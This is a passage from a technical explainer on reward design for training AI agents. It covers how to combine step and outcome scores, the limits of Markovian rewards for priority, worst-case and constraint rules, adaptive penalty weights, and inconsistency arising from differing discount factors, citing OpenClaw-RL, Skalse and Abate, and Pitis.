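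The smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence because the researchers evaluated saved versions of each model repeatedly but did not measure how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. Even random rewards raised completion on the ordinary tasks to 74.0%. The researchers also acknowledge that better performance doesn't show that credit reached the right steps, and that nobody compared the judge's criteria with human judgments.

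Completion rates provide little evidence about conduct, but the researchers also scored DRACO's attempts on the 21 fixed criteria, which it had not trained on. The attempts passed 91.3% of the time. With the fixed rubric, assigning credit by step helped most clearly with protecting secrets. A language model of the kind used in training gave these scores, so it could miss the same problems as the training model.

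Using GPT-5.4 as the judge cost $1,607 for a full training run. Letting the model judge itself cost $316, and the trained model still reached 81.1% on ordinary tasks. In a separate test, a simpler self-judge passed 30% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed and became more lenient as training continued, so it would miss some breaches of a privacy criterion.

### Adding outcome scores to step scores

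Many developers want to reward both good steps and a good result, so they add the two scores. Adding them weights the result against the steps, even if nobody chose the weighting. Suppose each good step scores 1, and success adds 1 to every step. A failed run of ten good steps scores 10, while a successful run of three scores only 6. If success instead adds 1 once, at the end, the successful run scores only 4. That bonus would have to exceed 7 for the successful run to score higher, and 47 if failed runs could last 50 steps. Averaging over steps instead of adding them gives the failed run 1 and the successful run 2, but padding a run with extra good steps can raise its average too.

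OpenClaw-RL, from March 2026, uses a reward of this kind for agents that work with tools and computers. Wang and colleagues set the reward for a step to

o + (r₁ + … + rₘ) / m

where o is the outcome of the whole attempt and r₁ to rₘ are a judge's m votes on the step, each 1, 0 or −1. They then group actions that have the same step number in different attempts, and standardise the rewards within each group, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.

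In the example, the failed attempt has a reward of 1 at each of its first three steps and the successful attempt has 2, so standardising gives −1 for the failed attempt and 1 for the successful one. From the fourth step on, the failed attempt has nothing to be compared with, and extra steps no longer help it. With more attempts, however, the groups for later steps would contain only the long attempts. Actions with the same step number may also come from very different situations, so a sensible action can score badly because the attempt was already going badly. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work grouped similar situations instead, but this is difficult for agents that use a command line.

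Standardising the sum of the outcome and the votes keeps the exchange rate between them. If success counts 1 and failure 0, a step with unanimous bad votes in a successful run gets 0, less than the 1 for a well-judged step in a failed run. The developer has to decide whether that is right. Standardising the outcome and the votes separately before adding them would make the exchange rate depend on the data. At a success rate of 50%, the gap between success and failure is 2 standard deviations, but at 2% it is about 7. As the agent improved from 2% to 50%, the difference between success and failure would therefore count for less relative to the votes.

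Combining the two scores raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools to solve AIME 2024 problems. For an agent that operated a graphical interface, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.33, on test tasks drawn from its training set. These results favour combining the scores, but they don't show that the combination weighs one score against the other as any person would.

### Rules that no step reward can express

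Even with perfect labels, a developer can't always combine criteria into one reward per step. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several criteria. They prove that a single Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current situation and action, can produce the same ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. The table lists four rules that no Markovian reward can reproduce, except in special cases.

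| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a step reward works after all |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | By the first criterion, using the next only to break ties | The criteria rank policies identically or in reverse, or don't distinguish them |
| Worst case | By whichever criterion has the lowest return | The same criterion is always lowest |
| Thresholds | By how many criteria reach a set level | No policy's choice of actions affects which levels it reaches |
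| Constraint | By the second criterion, once the first reaches a set level | All policies reach the level, none exceeds it, or both criteria rank policies alike |

The earlier coin toss between an unreadable report and a wrong one shows why the worst-case rule fails. The two kinds of report score (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the rule gives each a value of 0, but it gives the coin toss a value of 5 because its average scores are (5, 5). With a step reward, the expected return of the coin toss is halfway between the returns of the two policies, so it cannot be higher than both.

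A reward with a finite penalty cannot enforce a strict priority order, because a gain in usefulness can outweigh the penalty if intrusions are rare enough. Suppose a person puts privacy strictly ahead of usefulness, and the reward deducts 1,000 points for an intrusion. A policy that intrudes once in 2,000 tasks loses an average of half a point per task, so if it gains one point of usefulness per task, it scores higher than a policy that never intrudes. A larger penalty only lowers the rate of intrusion at which this happens.

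These results concern the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate note that any fixed policy that doesn't randomise is the best one under some reward. In a finite task, a large enough penalty also makes the best policy the one that a priority order would choose. But training may stop at a worse policy, in which case the ranking matters.

Step rewards also cannot express some other preferences, for different reasons. Someone might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually describe such caution by applying a curve to the total return, and Skalse and Abate prove that no step reward reproduces such a curve. They also consider instructions about what an agent must remain able to do, such as return to the start at any time. Step rewards typically cannot express these instructions either. A labeller needs more than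 a record of the attempt to judge whether the agent followed them, because the agent may never use the options it has to preserve.

### Working with such rules

Separate labels are especially useful when one criterion can veto an attempt, because the developer can apply the veto after collecting them. Suppose a privacy intrusion reduces an attempt's value to zero, however useful the attempt was. Overall verdicts then give every intrusive attempt the same 0, and the learner gets no information about how useful each one was. The combined label hides most of what happened, as with Ren and Xie's lock. Separate marks for privacy and usefulness keep both facts, so the developer can later relax the veto without new labels.

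The agent also has to remember more when each attempt is scored by its worst criterion, because its next choice depends on which criterion is behind. A developer can include the running totals in the description of the situation and give the lower one as a reward at the end. A veto needs only a record of whether a violation has happened. This added information makes a step reward possible, but it brings the problems of rare final rewards, and the data have to cover many more situations.

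A developer can limit an average by adjusting the penalty weight throughout training, as Dai and colleagues do. Suppose an article costs $2 and adds 3 points of usefulness, and the assistant may spend an average of $1 per task. It should buy the article half the time. With a fixed penalty below 1.5 points per dollar, it always buys, and with a higher one it never does. At exactly 1.5, buying and not buying score the same, so no fixed penalty makes buying half the time score higher than every other policy. Raising the penalty when average spending is above the limit and lowering it when spending is below can keep the average near $1.

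If a violation is unacceptable and a program can recognise it in advance, blocking the action is safer than penalising it. The reward then only has to rank the permitted actions. The developer can also let the person choose between several policies, as with Drago and colleagues' incomparable attempts.

### Criteria with different time horizons

Even a plain sum of criteria can fail if they discount the future differently. Pitis gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play matters little to her today. A day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the discounted values gives these totals:

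| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same choice with the same values, so she plays again. She ends up with the worst plan in the table because she always takes the first step of the plan that looks best.

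The type of feedback affects what a learner infers. If the learner asks a person each day whether she would rather play or work, she may choose play every time, and an assistant that learns from these answers will always choose play. If it asks her today to compare complete plans, she may prefer one day of play followed by work. She can answer both questions honestly, but a reward that depends only on the action can't fit both sets of answers.

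Pitis proves that no way of combining the criteria avoids this conflict in general. The proof assumes that preferences between gambles are consistent, that today's preferences about tomorrow agree with tomorrow's, and that she is indifferent overall whenever she is indifferent on every criterion. It also assumes that every criterion can affect the overall preference and that the method must work for any consistent preferences on the criteria, including those with different discount factors. If all the discount factors are equal, an ordinary step reward is possible.

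Letting the reward depend on the past solves this problem. Pitis does this by enlarging the situation and adding one parameter per criterion. In the example, the assistant can keep a weight for play relative to work, starting at 1 and multiplied by 0.5/0.9 each day. Today play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Tomorrow play drops to 0.28 while work stays at 0.3, so the assistant starts working, as planned. To use this method, a developer has to ask about timing for each criterion separately, for example how much a day of work next week is worth compared with one today.

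Keeping to the original plan has a drawback when the criteria belong to different people. Pitis imagines a household robot that serves a couple, who may not be equally patient. With the discount factors from the example, the less patient partner's weight would fall below 1% of the other's within ten days. The robot would follow the plan consistently but almost stop serving the less patient partner. Pitis therefore also describes a strategy called historical discounting, which gives up some consistency over time to treat different generations more fairly.
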